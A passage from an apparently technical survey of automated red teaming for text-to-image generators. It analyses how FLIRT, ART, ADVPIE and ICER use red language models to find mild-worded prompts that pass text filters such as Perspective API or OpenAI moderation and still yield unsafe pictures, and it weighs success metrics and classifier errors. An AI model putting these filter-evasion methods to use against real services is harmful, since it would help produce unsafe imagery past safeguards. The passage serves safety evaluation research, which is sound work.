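*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* tracked both success and variety in its three runs, which rewarded only success. As the attacks became more alike, the share of topics on which the first attempt succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 81%. Longer attacks explain part of the measured loss of variety, but the average distance between attacks of similar length still fell by about 30%.

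Success and variety moved in opposite directions for most of training, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.91. But both changed steadily with training time, so the correlations do not show that one caused the other. In two runs, variety rose at first, to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting value.

The mix of strategies distinguishes the first and third runs better than embedding distance, which fell by almost the same amount in both. At the end of the first run, 79% of the successful attacks belonged to one family of strategies. In the third run, four families had between 17% and 32% each. The third run also had the higher success rate, 81% compared with 73%. With only 26 topics in the test, this is a difference of two topics and could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that success required concentrating on one strategy.

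Some training methods achieve both high success and reasonable variety. The method in *Stable-GFlowNet* aims to produce each attack in proportion to its reward, instead of concentrating on the attacks with the highest reward. The paper reports a success rate of 92.55% with 134 unique attacks and a Self-BLEU of 0.64. An earlier version of the method had similar success but a Self-BLEU of 0.98, meaning its attacks were nearly identical. A high success rate did not require that much repetition in this comparison, although 0.64 still indicates a lot of shared wording.

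Variety may also help an attacker succeed on unfamiliar tasks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a diversity term slightly lowered success on the kinds of task used in training but raised it on other kinds. However, adding the term made training collapse under the settings that had worked best without it. FLIRT does not change the red LM's weights, so it should avoid this problem, but a tester would still need to try several values of λ2.

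These studies trained language models to attack other language models, so they are only indirect evidence about a list of four exemplars and an image generator. They suggest that the conflict depends partly on what a method rewards and how researchers count success. FLIRT's success rate counts the same prompt in full every time it works. Chin and colleagues instead removed each request from the test once ICER had found a successful rewrite, so repeating that rewrite earned no further credit. With this count, ICER had more strategies than FLIRT and a higher success rate on nudity requests against all six defended models.

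Plotting the number of distinct successful prompts, or distinct strategies, against λ2 would show how much of FLIRT's trade-off comes from counting repeats. If that number rose while the success rate fell, the diversity objective would be improving the search. If both fell, the less effective exemplars would be making the search worse, and a smaller λ2 would be better.

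## Keeping the wording of the prompts mild

A generator can produce an unsafe picture simply because the prompt requests one. If the red LM describes a violent scene in violent language and the generator draws it, the tester mainly learns that the generator follows instructions. Many image services also check the text before drawing, so such a prompt might never reach the model. Mild prompts are more informative because they reveal failures that a text filter wouldn't catch and failures that users might run into by accident.

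### The low-toxicity objective

Mehrabi and colleagues gave the Scoring rule an objective that favours inoffensive exemplars:

O_LT(X) = Σ [1 − toxicity(x)], summed over the prompts x in the list

The score toxicity(x) ranges from 0 to 1 and comes from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates online comments. A prompt adds almost 1 to the objective if it sounds harmless and almost nothing if it is very offensive.

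Each prompt contributes separately, so the greedy shortcut still works. With a weight of λ2 on low toxicity, a prompt's score becomes

s(x) = Q16(x) + NudeNet(x) + λ2 × [1 − toxicity(x)]

The next table adds made-up toxicity scores to the earlier example list. A new prompt, E, has just succeeded.

| Prompt | Effectiveness | Toxicity | Score at λ2 = 0 | Score at λ2 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.50 |
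| B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.65 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.30 |
| E (new) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.35 |

Without the objective, E replaces C, which is the least effective exemplar but also the mildest. With the objective, E replaces D instead. B stays in both cases because its picture scored so high. The objective therefore discourages offensive wording without forbidding it. At λ2 = 0.5, a difference in toxicity can change the score by at most 0.5 points, while effectiveness can vary by 2 points.

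The red LM's instruction still asks for inappropriate content, so any change in its wording has to come from the exemplars.

### Results on the five targets

Mehrabi and colleagues compared λ2 = 0 with λ2 = 0.5, using GPT-Neo and the detailed seeds of Set 1. They counted a prompt as toxic if its Perspective score was 0.5 or higher.

| Target | Toxic prompts, λ2 = 0 | Toxic prompts, λ2 = 0.5 | Attack success, λ2 = 0 | Attack success, λ2 = 0.5 |
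|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 82.7% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 53.6% |
| Weak | 43.6% | 0.0% | 84.7% | 98.2% |
| Medium | 11.5% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 72.7% |
| Strong | 1.2% | 0.5% | 86.8% | 70.0% |
| Max | 18.8% | 1.8% | 36.2% | 21.6% |

The objective nearly eliminated toxic prompts on every target. Attack success fell by about 40 points on plain Stable Diffusion and by between 9 and 17 points on Medium, Strong and Max, but rose by 13.5 points on Weak.

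For a tester who wants mild prompts, the share of prompts that are both mild and successful matters more than the overall success rate. Mehrabi and colleagues do not report this share, but their figures put limits on it. If S is the success rate and T is the share of toxic prompts, the share of mild, successful prompts is at least S − T and at most the smaller of S and 100% − T.

| Target | Mild successes, λ2 = 0 | Mild successes, λ2 = 0.5 |
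|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10.5–17.3% | 46.9–53.6% |
| Weak | 41.1–56.4% | 98.2% |
| Medium | 70.5–82.0% | 72.3–72.7% |
| Strong | 85.6–86.8% | 69.5–70.0% |
| Max | 17.4–36.2% | 19.8–21.6% |

By this count, the objective helped a great deal on plain Stable Diffusion, even though it cut the success rate by more than 40%. It also helped on Weak. It seems to have done harm on Strong, probably because only 1.2% of the prompts were toxic before the objective was added, which left little room for improvement. The figures for Medium and Max are inconclusive.

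Even without any reward for mildness, the share of toxic prompts fell as the defence grew stronger, from 82.7% on plain Stable Diffusion to 43.6%, 11.5% and then 1.2% on Strong, before rising again on Max. The defence steers pictures away from a text that names unsafe content, so it may work best against prompts that name such content openly. If so, the loop would keep the milder prompts because they are the ones that succeed.

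Repetition could also explain much of this pattern. Each figure comes from a single run, and Mehrabi and colleagues do not report the unique-prompt rate for this experiment. A run that kept repeating one mild prompt that worked would have a very high success rate and almost no toxic wording. This is a particular concern for the 98.2% on Weak, where Scoring repeated itself heavily with BLOOM as the red LM.

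A tester could add the diversity objective with a third weight, but Mehrabi and colleagues report no test of all three objectives together.

### What a toxicity score misses

Jigsaw built Perspective for online discussions. It defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that would probably drive people away from a discussion (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). A calm description of a corpse insults nobody, so it can get a low toxicity score no matter how disturbing the resulting picture is.

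The first round of the Adversarial Nibbler challenge, which rewarded harmless-looking prompts that produced unsafe pictures, shows how large this gap can be. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) compared human raters' judgments of the prompts with the outputs of several text classifiers in *Adversarial Nibbler*. They counted a prompt as safe if at least three of five raters called it safe.

| Text classifier | Prompts flagged | Share of unsafe prompts caught | Share of safe prompts flagged |
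|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.26% | under 1% | 0% |
| Group of five private classifiers | 23% | 31% | 16% |
| Open classifier trained on Reddit posts | 54% | 61% | 48% |

The raters judged about 48% of the prompts unsafe. Perspective missed nearly all of these, even though the researchers flagged any prompt that scored 0.7 on any of six attributes, including threats and profanity. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers because the raters saw the picture before they judged the prompt, and an innocent phrase can look suspicious next to a gory image. But the three rows also disagree strongly with one another, so whether a prompt counts as mild depends heavily on which classifier a tester uses.

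A list of banned words can be stricter than Perspective too. Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023), in *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, checked the I2P prompts against a list of about 800 words that Midjourney had banned. The list would have blocked 34% of the prompts, whereas Perspective rated only 1.5% as toxic. The blocked share was nearly four times as high for sexual content as for hate.

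Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that FLIRT can get past unsafe-prompt filters. Their experiment shows this only for Perspective at a threshold of 0.5, which is a lenient filter for image prompts. A generated prompt that names nudity or blood in neutral language could pass it and still fail Midjourney's list. A tester who wants to know what a particular service would let through would do better to run that service's own filter and add only the prompts it accepts to the exemplar list.

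Perspective also mistakes harmless text for toxic text. In early tests, Jigsaw found that it rated harmless sentences as toxic just because they named an identity such as being gay. Hartmann and colleagues describe later studies in which it flagged LGBTQIA+ content and African-American English too often. Using a score like this as an objective could push the red LM away from prompts that mention such groups, so it would test less often whether the generator demeans them.

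### The end of Perspective API

Testers will soon be unable to use the objective in its original form because the service it relies on closes after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no help with moving to another tool.

Exact replication was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes researchers rescoring old texts with a later version. The number of prompts labelled toxic in one widely used collection fell by 49%, according to Hartmann and colleagues' summary, and the ranking of 37 language models by toxicity also changed. If two FLIRT runs were months apart, a drop in toxic prompts between them could therefore come partly from changes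 in the classifier.

Any classifier that returns a number between 0 and 1 can replace Perspective in the formula, so the harder part is choosing one. Detoxify, a popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released and reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free and covers thirteen categories of content, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with fixed versions for new projects. Some of these, such as Llama Guard, let the user write the policy. A custom policy would suit image prompts better than a definition of rudeness, provided the tester publishes it with the results.

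### ART and the ordinary user

*ART* (2024) makes a broader objection to methods like FLIRT. It argues that most red teaming of image generators is designed around malicious users, although nearly all users are benign and can still get unsafe images by accident. A prompt filter doesn't catch these cases because the prompts themselves are safe. *ART* therefore argues that a red-teaming method should search only among safe prompts.

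The paper introduces a method, also called ART, that does this with two specially trained models. A vision-language model, which can read pictures and text, looks at the latest picture and suggests how to change the prompt. A language model then rewrites the prompt. After 50 rounds, four text detectors and six image detectors evaluate the results. A prompt succeeds if no text detector flags it and at least one image detector flags at least one of five pictures.

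On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 87.56% of ART's prompts passed all four text detectors, and 56.25% of all its prompts succeeded. The success rates on two other versions of Stable Diffusion were 57.87% and 63.31%. Captions of everyday photographs succeeded 6.27% of the time under the same rules, which roughly indicates how often five pictures and six detectors produce a hit by chance.

The comparison with captions also weakens the argument about ordinary users. ART starts with a harmless prompt, but it also receives a category such as hate or violence and keeps rewriting the prompt to bring the picture closer to that category. Few ordinary users would do that for 50 rounds. ART's prompts show that mild wording can produce unsafe pictures, but its success rates do not show how often this happens in normal use.

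*ART* criticises FLIRT for relying only on feedback from images, which it says makes FLIRT's prompts highly toxic. It leaves FLIRT out of its baselines on the grounds that all FLIRT's prompts are harmful. Both of its examples appear in the sample of prompts that Mehrabi and colleagues published. FLIRT's results on plain Stable Diffusion suggest that the criticism is fair when the Scoring rule rewards only attack effectiveness. But *ART* overlooks FLIRT's low-toxicity objective, which adds feedback from the prompt text. FLIRT with that objective would have been a reasonable baseline, though many of its prompts might still have failed ART's four detectors.

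The paper also states that FLIRT needs gradients from the target model, "directly or indirectly". Computing a gradient, the effect of a small change in the input, requires access to the model's internals, but FLIRT works with black-box access. "Indirectly" may refer to the way FLIRT's prompts adapt to a particular target, but ART also adapts to its target, because its suggestions depend on the target's pictures.

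### How ADVPIE searches for mild prompts

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents ADVPIE, a method that counts a prompt as successful only if its wording is mild enough to pass OpenAI's moderation service and an image judge rates the resulting picture unsafe.

Like FLIRT, ADVPIE learns from earlier attempts without retraining any model. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters writes the prompts, and Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, evaluates both the prompt and the picture. For each, Gemma returns a safe or unsafe label, a harmfulness score between −1 and 1, a category and a short explanation. The prompt writer receives this feedback, whereas FLIRT's red LM is given only the exemplars.

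The writer also receives a set of the earlier prompts that produced the most harmful pictures, much like FLIRT's exemplar list. A comparison of the last two attempts lets it continue in the more successful direction.

ADVPIE then changes how the writer chooses its words. After each attempt, it calculates a combined score:

combined score = 0.8 × image harmfulness − 0.2 × text harmfulness

The program gives this score to every word or part of a word in the prompt and averages each one's scores across all attempts. It then makes words with a high average somewhat more likely in later prompts and words with a low average less likely. The boost for a successful word shrinks with repeated use, which should help prevent the kind of copying that affects Scoring.

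If prompt A scores 0.9 for its picture and 0.8 for its text, and prompt B scores 0.8 and −0.5, their combined scores are 0.56 and 0.74. ADVPIE therefore ranks B higher, although B's picture is slightly less harmful. Relative to the range of the scores, the text has a quarter of the picture's weight. FLIRT's low-toxicity objective gives the text the same relative weight at λ2 = 0.5, so the weights alone are unlikely to explain any difference in results between the two methods.

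### FLIRT and ADVPIE compared

Ma and colleagues tested both methods on eleven categories of content, the seven that FLIRT covers plus deception, politics, public health and spam. Each method had 20 rounds to refine each starting prompt, with three pictures per round, and a single unsafe picture counted as success. Because FLIRT's usual scoring often leads to explicit prompts, Ma and colleagues gave it ADVPIE's combined score. They also ran every method on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

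The table gives attack success rates under three image judges. Gemma and LLaVA Guard are vision-language models, and SafeSearch is a Google service that mainly detects adult content and violence. The two safety-tuned models were trained to avoid unsafe content and are different from Safe Stable Diffusion.

| Target | Gemma: FLIRT | Gemma: ADVPIE | LLaVA Guard: FLIRT | LLaVA Guard: ADVPIE | SafeSearch: FLIRT | SafeSearch: ADVPIE |
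|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned 1.5 | 33.26% | 30.45% | 24.14% | 24.73% | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| Safety-tuned 2.1 | 29.97% | 32.52% | 21.14% | 23.61% | 0.58% | 0.59% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 50.06% | 57.83% | 43.36% | 45.41% | 1.31% | 1.70% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 49.34% | 58.71% | 40.50% | 49.64% | 0.88% | 1.21% |
| Stable Diffusion API | 38.27% | 50.45% | 29.00% | 38.00% | 0.54% | 1.15% |

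ADVPIE had the higher rate in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Its lead was largest on FLUX and on the commercial Stable Diffusion API, where the service's own moderation replaced OpenAI's as the text filter. On the safety-tuned models the two methods were within 3 points of each other, and Ma and colleagues don't report how much results varied between repeated runs, so it is unclear which method is better on those models.

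FLIRT still did well for a method from 2023. It beat ART on all four open models under Gemma and LLaVA Guard, although ART did slightly better on the commercial API. Like the low-toxicity experiment, this suggests that FLIRT's tendency towards explicit prompts comes largely from what it rewards.

FLIRT's seed prompts may also have put it at a disadvantage. They came from its official code and openly describe unsafe scenes, while GPT-4o wrote 30 safe starting prompts per category for the benchmark. Starting FLIRT with mild exemplars would better separate the effect of the method from that of the seeds.

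The averages also don't show how widely results differed between categories. On the safety-tuned 1.5 model, with Gemma as judge, FLIRT scored higher than ADVPIE on hate (67.0% against 42.0%), deception (69.5% against 52.9%) and spam (64.7% against 36.8%). On violence it scored only 2.2%, against ADVPIE's 18.9%. A likely reason is that violent prompts modelled on FLIRT's seeds rarely got past the text filter.

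FLIRT's only win in the table depends on the four added categories. Averaged over the seven categories FLIRT was designed for, its success rate on that model was 25.3%, below ADVPIE's 29.1%. It is debatable whether a picture of spam adverts should count as a safety failure, but this benchmark gives it the same weight as a picture of violence.

### Which parts of ADVPIE matter

Ma and colleagues removed parts of ADVPIE one at a time and tested each version on sexual content with the safety-tuned 2.1 model. The last column below is the success rate divided by the share of prompts that passed the text filter, which is how often an accepted prompt led to an unsafe picture.

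| Version | Passed text filter | Success (Gemma) | Success among accepted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ADVPIE | 54.83% | 37.67% | 69% |
| Without explanations | 47.17% | 30.50% | 65% |
| Without any structured feedback | 48.33% | 27.33% | 57% |
| Without adjusted word choice | 45.17% | 24.50% | 54% |
| Without earlier successes and comparisons | 37.83% | 21.83% | 58% |

Even the full method had nearly half its prompts rejected, so keeping them mild was a large part of the difficulty. Removing the earlier successes and comparisons hurt performance the most, even more than removing the structured feedback, mainly because the filter stopped more prompts. Ma and colleagues suggest that without concrete examples, the writer tends to produce prompts that are either ineffective or too explicit.

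This supports the idea behind FLIRT's exemplar list, since good examples apparently help a model keep its prompts mild as well as succeed. But the adjusted word choice mattered about as much, and FLIRT has no equivalent. The evidence covers only one category on one target, and the parts might rank differently in importance for violence or hate.

ADVPIE's success rate also improved with more rounds, rising for about 250 rounds in a longer run on the same model before levelling off. The main benchmark stopped after 20 rounds, whereas FLIRT's original experiments ran for 1,000 turns, so the ranking could change if the benchmark ran longer.

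### Human judgements of prompts and pictures

A prompt can pass a text filter and still look harmful to a person. Some of ADVPIE's published examples describe injury and panic quite openly, although the commercial service accepted them. Ma and colleagues therefore asked three trained annotators to judge 220 prompt-picture pairs per method on each of the four open models. A pair counted as a success if the prompt looked benign and the picture was harmful. The annotators discussed some examples beforehand to agree on a standard.

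| Target | FLIRT: majority | ADVPIE: majority | FLIRT: at least one annotator | ADVPIE: at least one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned 1.5 | 6.0% | 11.5% | 24.5% | 34.0% |
| Safety-tuned 2.1 | 4.0% | 15.0% | 23.0% | 33.5% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 5.0% | 11.0% | 30.5% | 37.0% |

ADVPIE led on all four models, including the safety-tuned 1.5 model, where FLIRT had led in Gemma's ratings. ADVPIE's majority rate was about two to four times FLIRT's on the targets in the table. These larger gaps are better evidence for ADVPIE's advantage on mild prompts than the small gaps in the automatic results.

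The absolute success rates were much lower when people judged the pairs than when classifiers did, which also raises doubts about the classifiers. All three annotators agreed on a success for at most 3% of ADVPIE's pairs on any model. On FLUX, at least one annotator saw a success in 37% of ADVPIE's pairs, but all three did in only 2%. People evidently disagree a good deal about which prompts are innocent, which pictures are harmful, or both.

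## How far the image classifiers can be trusted to steer and to grade

FLIRT uses Q16 and NudeNet both to choose which prompts become exemplars and to compute the final success rate, so an error in either classifier affects both. Suppose prompt A produces a harmless beach scene and NudeNet gives it 0.9. A joins the exemplar list, the red LM writes more beach scenes, and NudeNet flags most of those too, counting each as a success. The run could report a 90% success rate even if none of its pictures were unsafe.

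Misses are harder to notice than false alarms, which inflate the success rate. If both classifiers miss an unsafe picture, its prompt counts as a failure and never joins the list, so it doesn't lead the red LM to write similar prompts. The search can therefore overlook a whole type of unsafe picture.

### False alarms under the either-classifier rule

Counting a picture as unsafe if either classifier flags it catches more unsafe pictures than using one classifier alone, but it also combines their false alarms. If each classifier wrongly flags 10% of safe pictures and their errors are independent, the chance that a safe picture passes both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the rule wrongly flags 19%. The figure would be 10% if the classifiers always erred on the same pictures and 20% if they never did.

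How much this matters depends on how many pictures are actually unsafe. The next table assumes that the rule catches 90% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags 19% of safe ones.

| Pictures that are really unsafe | Reported success rate | Share of successes that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.6% | 80% |
| 30% | 40.3% | 33% |
| 80% | 75.8% | 5% |

Low success rates are therefore the least reliable. If false alarms were as common in FLIRT's experiments as Schramowski and colleagues suspected they were on I2P at Max strength, they could account for much of stochastic few-shot's 14.1% success rate on Max. They could not explain Scoring's 90.8% on Medium unless the search had settled on prompts that the classifiers misjudge.

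In *RISE* (2026), which tests newer image generators, the researchers check all the results by hand when a success rate is in single digits, because most of the flagged pictures could be false positives. The paper's 0.9% success rate for self-injury on DALL·E 3 is based entirely on these checks.

### Scores from a single picture

FLIRT scores each prompt from a single picture, so a weak prompt can enter the list by luck. Suppose the red LM writes 100 weak prompts that each produce an unsafe picture 20% of the time, and 10 strong prompts that each do so 90% of the time. On average, 20 weak prompts and 9 strong ones will succeed, so more than two-thirds of the successful prompts are weak. If the tester generated a second picture from each of these 29 prompts, only about 12 of the new pictures would be unsafe.

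The overall success rate is still fair in this respect, since every turn produces a new picture and good and bad luck average out. The problem is with the prompts the loop selects. If all successful prompts were equally good, with scores spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.4, the four highest scores would average about 1.22 after ten successes and about 1.38 after 100. The list would seem to improve steadily under the Scoring rule, but its prompts would still average 1.0 if the program scored them again.

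Chin and colleagues measured how reliable successful prompts are by generating five new pictures from each. Prompts from the competing methods mostly produced only one or two unsafe pictures, while ICER's more often produced three or more. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a study of models retrained to avoid nudity, generates 20 pictures from each of 100 prompts and has people label them. Twenty pictures are enough to estimate a prompt's success rate to within about 20 percentage points, and so to distinguish a weak prompt from a strong one.

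Generating several pictures per prompt helps only if the tester averages their scores or requires more than one to be flagged as unsafe. ICER's main experiments did neither, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one of its three pictures was flagged. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of safe pictures and its errors are independent, a harmless prompt would count as a success 27% of the time. Requiring two flagged pictures out of three would reduce this to 2.8%.

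In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. If NudeNet mistakes swimwear for nudity, it will probably do so in all three pictures, and neither averaging nor a majority rule will help. A FLIRT tester could still remove much of the chance variation between pictures by generating new ones only for prompts that are about to enter the list, which would take fewer pictures than making several every turn.

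### The label-flip test

To test how classifier errors could affect their findings, Mehrabi and colleagues randomly flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the classifiers' labels, so that some safe pictures counted as unsafe and vice versa. They ran the test on plain Stable Diffusion with the Set 1 seeds, where Scoring reached 93.2% without added noise.

| Method | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
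| Scoring | 89.0% | 87.9% | 77.6% |
| Scoring-LIFO | 77.3% | 73.4% | 70.5% |
| LIFO | 75.6% | 73.7% | 66.1% |
| FIFO | 39.0% | 72.6% | 39.6% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 36.7% | 36.9% | 40.5% |

Scoring performed best at every noise level, and Mehrabi and colleagues concluded that their findings were robust to imperfect classifiers. FIFO's results nearly doubled between 5% and 10% noise and then fell back. More noise should not improve a search, so this swing probably reflects ordinary variation between single runs.

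The paper does not state whether the success rates use the flipped labels or the original ones, and this affects what the table means. If p is the success rate on the original labels and ε is the share flipped, the rate on the flipped labels is

measured rate = p × (1 − ε) + (1 − p) × ε

Flipping pulls every rate towards 50%, so high rates fall and low rates rise even if the search itself is unaffected. The table shows this pattern, with Scoring falling and few-shot rising slightly. Solving the formula for p gives the rates that the original labels would have shown if the table uses flipped ones:

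| Method | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 93.3% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 35.2% | 33.6% | 34.2% |

Few-shot's rate becomes almost constant, which makes sense for a method that never updates its pool. This suggests that the table uses flipped labels and that the noise did not lower Scoring's rate. If the table uses the original labels, 20% noise lowered Scoring's rate by about 16 points. One run per cell is too few to tell which reading is right, but Scoring leads under both.

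Scoring may also have had some protection against flipped labels that the other rules lacked. Mehrabi and colleagues describe flipping the labels but do not mention changing the classifier's probabilities. If the probabilities stayed the same, a safe picture with a flipped label would still have a low score, so its prompt would rarely beat any exemplar on the list, whereas FIFO would add that prompt immediately.

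### Why random flips miss systematic errors

A random flip changes the label of a single picture rather than a whole type of picture. If a flip lets a harmless prompt into the list, the red LM may imitate that prompt, but the classifier will usually label the new pictures correctly and the imitations will fail, so the search has little chance to exploit the error.

Real classifiers tend to make more errors on some kinds of picture than on others. Consider two classifiers, each tested on 1,000 safe pictures, of which 100 show swimwear. The first wrongly flags 90 pictures at random, and the second wrongly flags 90 of the swimwear pictures and nothing else. Both have a false-alarm rate of 9%, but if a loop starts writing harmless swimwear prompts, false alarms would count as successes for about 9% of its pictures with the first classifier and 90% with the second.

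Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, warn that nudity detectors confuse harmless exposure, such as swimwear and athletic clothing, with harmful content. This error matters especially for Safe Stable Diffusion, because its Medium setting tends to add bikinis to figures that would otherwise be nude. If NudeNet flagged those pictures, the loop would record a successful attack each time the defence worked as intended.

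A better test would give the classifiers a consistent flaw. For example, a tester could have the program count every picture with a dog as unsafe, then measure how often dogs appear as the run continues. Scoring might do worst on this test because it is the best of the rules at finding and keeping whatever scores highly.

### Measured accuracy of Q16 and NudeNet

Chin and colleagues found "numerous false alarms" with NudeNet's classifier at FLIRT's threshold of 0.5. They raised the threshold to 0.8 for counting successes but used 0.6 for adding prompts to ICER's memory, because borderline examples improved the search even though more of them were false alarms. FLIRT's single threshold cannot serve both purposes equally well.

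ICER's stricter threshold does not necessarily make its success rates more reliable than FLIRT's, because ICER counts a prompt as successful if even one of three pictures is flagged. If NudeNet wrongly flagged 10% of safe pictures at a threshold of 0.5, the higher threshold would have to reduce that to about 3.5% to keep the false-alarm rate per prompt at 10%.

*UnsafeBench* offers the most direct evaluation of FLIRT's rule. On about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures that its team labelled by hand, the rule had an F1 score of 0.665 over the categories that Q16 and NudeNet cover. Performance on AI-generated pictures varied widely:

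| Category | Classifier | F1 on AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Shocking | Q16 | 0.836 |
| Violence | Q16 | 0.612 |
| Sexual | NudeNet | 0.596 |
| Self-harm | Q16 | 0.521 |
| Illegal activity | Q16 | 0.497 |
| Harassment | Q16 | 0.416 |
| Hate | Q16 | 0.336 |

The low score for hate makes FLIRT's results weak evidence of how often a generator produces hateful pictures. On real and AI-generated pictures combined, Q16 missed 31% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones in that category. These pictures are difficult to classify, since the team found them by searching for unsafe keywords, and the human annotators agreed only moderately.

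More recently, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) tested NudeNet in *KidsNanny* as a competitor to their company's product. On 1,054 pictures from the sexual category of *UnsafeBench*, NudeNet caught 78% of the unsafe pictures, and 74% of the pictures it flagged were unsafe. It therefore caught about 534 of the 683 unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged about 188 of the 371 safe ones, or 51%. The company has an interest in its competitors doing badly, but others can check the results because the model and the labelled pictures are available.

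All the tested classifiers had a false-alarm rate of about 1% on a separate collection of pictures without people. NudeNet's rate was 51% on the first collection, which is strong evidence that its errors are systematic. FLIRT runs use prompts meant to produce inappropriate content, so their harmless pictures probably look more like the first collection than the second.

Some false alarms come from how the tester defines an inappropriate picture. *SHIFT* (2026) still uses the either-classifier rule, with a newer NudeNet detector that marks individual body parts. It counts a picture as inappropriate if the detector finds any of nine exposed parts, including feet, armpits and the belly. *AEGIS* (2026) also counts those three. A harmless picture of somebody walking barefoot could therefore count as a successful attack.

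NudeNet also misses some nudity. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) reports that NudeNet missed between 4.4% and 14.4% of unsafe pictures, depending on the test, often because the picture was poor quality or the body parts were small. *UnsafeBench* found that artistic styles and grids of small pictures also led to misses. In FLIRT, such misses would push the search towards clear, realistic pictures and away from paintings, even if the generator's defences were weaker for paintings.

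### Grading with a separate judge

The simplest safeguard is to grade the results with a classifier that was not used in the search. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this when evaluating a defence. Its training reward uses NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, so the final evaluation adds Q16, which the training never used. The ranking of the methods stayed the same.

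*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that its method kept its lead when a second classifier replaced NudeNet. In its violence tests, Q16 and GPT-4o scores had a correlation of 0.943 across models and settings. Classifiers can agree on average even when they disagree about many individual images, which is some reason to trust FLIRT's comparisons more than its exact success rates.

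Averages are less reassuring when a run repeats prompts. If a classifier consistently misjudges one prompt that accounts for half of the 1,000 turns, the success rate can change by 50 percentage points. Scoring and FIFO are therefore more vulnerable to such errors than LIFO, which seldom repeated prompts.

In the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, FLIRT's success rate on the four open models was 7 to 9 percentage points lower when LLaVA Guard graded the images than when Gemma did. Gemma's scores had also steered the search, but the gap alone does not show that the search exploited Gemma's errors, because ART, which did not use Gemma to search, had gaps of 5 to 12 points. On three targets, FLIRT's success rate was 30–49% when graded by Gemma but 4–6% by majority vote of human annotators, who also had to judge the prompt benign for a case to count as a success.

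Newer judges are only a partial solution. Kil and colleagues grade pictures with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, partly because older classifiers can rate a blurred or ruined picture as safe and so make a defence look better than it is. On a benchmark of 672 pairs, Qwen picked the safer picture in 94.7% of the pairs it did not rate as ties, but in only 41.8% of all pairs, so it must have rated more than half of them as ties.

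Checking a sample by hand can show which classifier suits a particular set of pictures. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 generated pictures. Stable Diffusion's safety checker matched the labels 59.0% of the time, a second classifier 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service 89.2%, so the researchers used OpenAI's service.

A sample checked by a person can also correct a success rate for false alarms. Suppose a run reports 85% and a tester finds that 150 of 200 randomly chosen successes are really unsafe. The corrected rate is 0.75 × 85%, or about 64%, with a margin of roughly 5 points either way. Finding the misses would require a second sample, from the pictures that neither classifier flagged. Mehrabi and colleagues note that people could replace the classifiers, but preferred automatic grading because it exposes people to less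 disturbing material. Checking a few hundred pictures per run would expose people to much less of it than grading all 1,000.

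## Drawing exemplars from a growing memory

In the experiments by Mehrabi and colleagues, Scoring often found hundreds of different successful prompts in a run, but its exemplar list held only four at a time. A prompt that left the list could return only if the red LM wrote it again. ICER, the rewriting method from Chin and colleagues, instead draws its exemplars from a pool that grows as the search succeeds.

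### What the memory stores

Each entry in ICER's memory has a request that the target model resisted, a rewrite of it, and a record of how well the pair has worked as an exemplar. The memory starts with three pairs that only demonstrate the rewriting task. For each attempt, the program shows the red LM three entries and asks it to rewrite another request in the same way.

ICER adds a rewrite to its memory if the resulting image resembles the one from the original request and passes an unsafe-content threshold of 0.6. ICER's other threshold is 0.8, so the memory also contains near-successes.

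FLIRT's Scoring rule and ADVPIE both rate a prompt by the picture it produced, while ICER rates an entry by what the red LM writes after reading it. The two ratings can differ because a prompt may succeed for reasons that do not carry over to other subjects. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) reports this problem in agents that imitate their own past successes. Some successful attempts led to failures when the agent used them as examples, because they had succeeded despite bad decisions. Under Scoring, a prompt like that could stay on the list for hundreds of turns, whereas in ICER its record gets worse each time it leads to a failure.

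### Thompson sampling

Always showing the three entries with the best records could miss a better entry that is too new to have been tested. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, is one of the oldest solutions.

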